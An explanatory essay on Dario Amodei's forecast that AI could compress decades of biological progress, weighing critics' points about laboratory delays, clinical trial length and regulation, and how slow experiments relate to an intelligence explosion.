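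Amodei is very sceptical that AI could produce a century of progress in a year. Experiments have to wait for cells and animals to grow, some discoveries have to come before others, and researchers must repeat experiments to learn things they can't deduce. AI might also lack good data, face systems too chaotic to predict, or have to respect laws and people's wishes. The 1/*s* rule allows a tenfold speed-up in a single chain of experiments only if unavoidable waiting takes up at most a tenth of the present time. The rule limits the field as a whole less, because researchers can pursue many chains at once.

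### Replies from biologists

Niko McCarty, an editor who writes about biology, shares Amodei's hopes but thinks Amodei gives too little attention to the tools that biologists need first. McCarty notes in *Levers for Biological Progress* (2024) that copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells takes up to a week, and that human cells divide about once a day. Biologists often have to test a plant gene in a bacterium to learn whether it will produce a working protein there. One laboratory spent six months tracing a project's failure to a chemical leaking from a rubber seal. To find the leak, a robot would have had to detect an oily film that nobody had told it to look for.

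McCarty also describes ways around some of these delays. Bacteria from a salt marsh can double every 9.4 minutes, less than half the time the usual laboratory species takes, and a hundredfold fall in the price of making DNA would let researchers run many more experiments. He thinks people could solve these problems without AI, but probably faster with it. Amodei expects AI to invent this kind of tool, so their views are closer than they first appear.

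Amodei and Teslo disagree more sharply about clinical trials. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, and that a very effective drug would get through much faster, as the COVID vaccines did in nine months. Teslo replies that Amodei has confused a drug's chance of success with the time it takes to find out whether it works. *AI in Medicine* (Petrie-Flom Center, August 2026) makes a similar point, that AI may make promising molecules much easier to find but do little to shorten the time it takes to prove they work in patients.

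A much better drug would need a much smaller and shorter trial. Suppose 2% of untreated patients break a bone each year, and researchers give a drug to 1,000 people and a placebo to another 1,000. If the drug prevents every fracture, after a year they should see about 20 fractures in the placebo group and none in the drug group, which would be very convincing. If it prevents 30%, they should see about 20 and 14, which could easily be chance. But a better drug doesn't shorten the trial when the harm or benefit takes decades to appear. Researchers can't show in a year that a drug lets healthy forty-year-olds live to 120, unless they find an early sign in the body that reliably predicts it.

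Teslo adds that AI needs data from human trials to design better drugs. Better AI therefore depends partly on faster trials, and she thinks the speed of trials depends mostly on regulation. On the economics blog Marginal Revolution, the author also expected slower progress than Amodei did, because he thought institutional and legal constraints would limit it more. These critics disagree with Amodei about how much AI will speed up biology, but none claims that it won't. His tenfold figure seems more plausible for laboratory tools than for approved medicines.

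### Late cures and an early explosion

This dispute is mainly about what happens after an intelligence explosion, though people often treat it as being about the explosion itself. *Situational Awareness Summarized* presents former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that hugely accelerating AI research requires automating only AI research, not every kind of work. *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* quotes a footnote in which Amodei makes the same distinction, expecting AI to keep getting smarter quickly while other factors limit how much it speeds up the rest of science.

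Suppose AI systems take over all AI research on the same day that a new osteoporosis drug enters its final trial. The results might not arrive for four years, even if AI surpassed human ability in every field within the first year. An intelligence explosion could therefore have happened even if few new cures had appeared. Dangerous inventions that need slow physical experiments would be delayed too, which is why Luuk thinks such experiments offer some protection against a superintelligent machine.

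Slow clinical trials could hold back an intelligence explosion indirectly if AI companies rely on income from new drugs, because they would have less to spend on chips. But these companies already earn money from software and other work that doesn't need clinical trials, so the effect is probably small.

### If AI did need a discovery about the brain

Even if the critics are right that AI can't take over all AI research until neuroscientists make some discovery about the brain, AI might help make that discovery. Amodei thinks his estimate for biology applies to neuroscience too, partly because researchers can experiment on artificial networks much more easily than on brains. They have already found one mechanism in AI systems that other scientists later found in mice. But he expects uploading a human mind to take longer than the 5 to 10 years he allows for his other predictions.

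His estimate doesn't carry over directly, because it assumes an AI that is already smarter than a Nobel Prize winner. If AI needs a discovery about the brain to reach that level, only a weaker AI can help to make it. That AI could still read the literature, trace neurons in microscope images and design experiments, as AI systems partly do now.

Suppose the discovery would take forty years at today's pace, with ten of those spent raising animals, training them and recording from their brains. If AI made the other thirty years of work three times faster, the discovery would take twenty years. If AI did that work instantly, the discovery would still take ten years, unless someone found a quicker way to do the experiments. Speeding up the experiments is difficult because of the limits on recording from living brains, and researchers can do far less to a person's brain than to a mouse's.

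How long laboratory experiments would delay an intelligence explosion depends on what AI researchers still need to learn from biology. If they need to know how particular synapses change over months, someone has to observe synapses for that long. If they need only the cortex's learning procedure, an AI could turn each existing theory of it into a program and test which programs learn well. Most of the search would then run on computers, at the speed of AI research.
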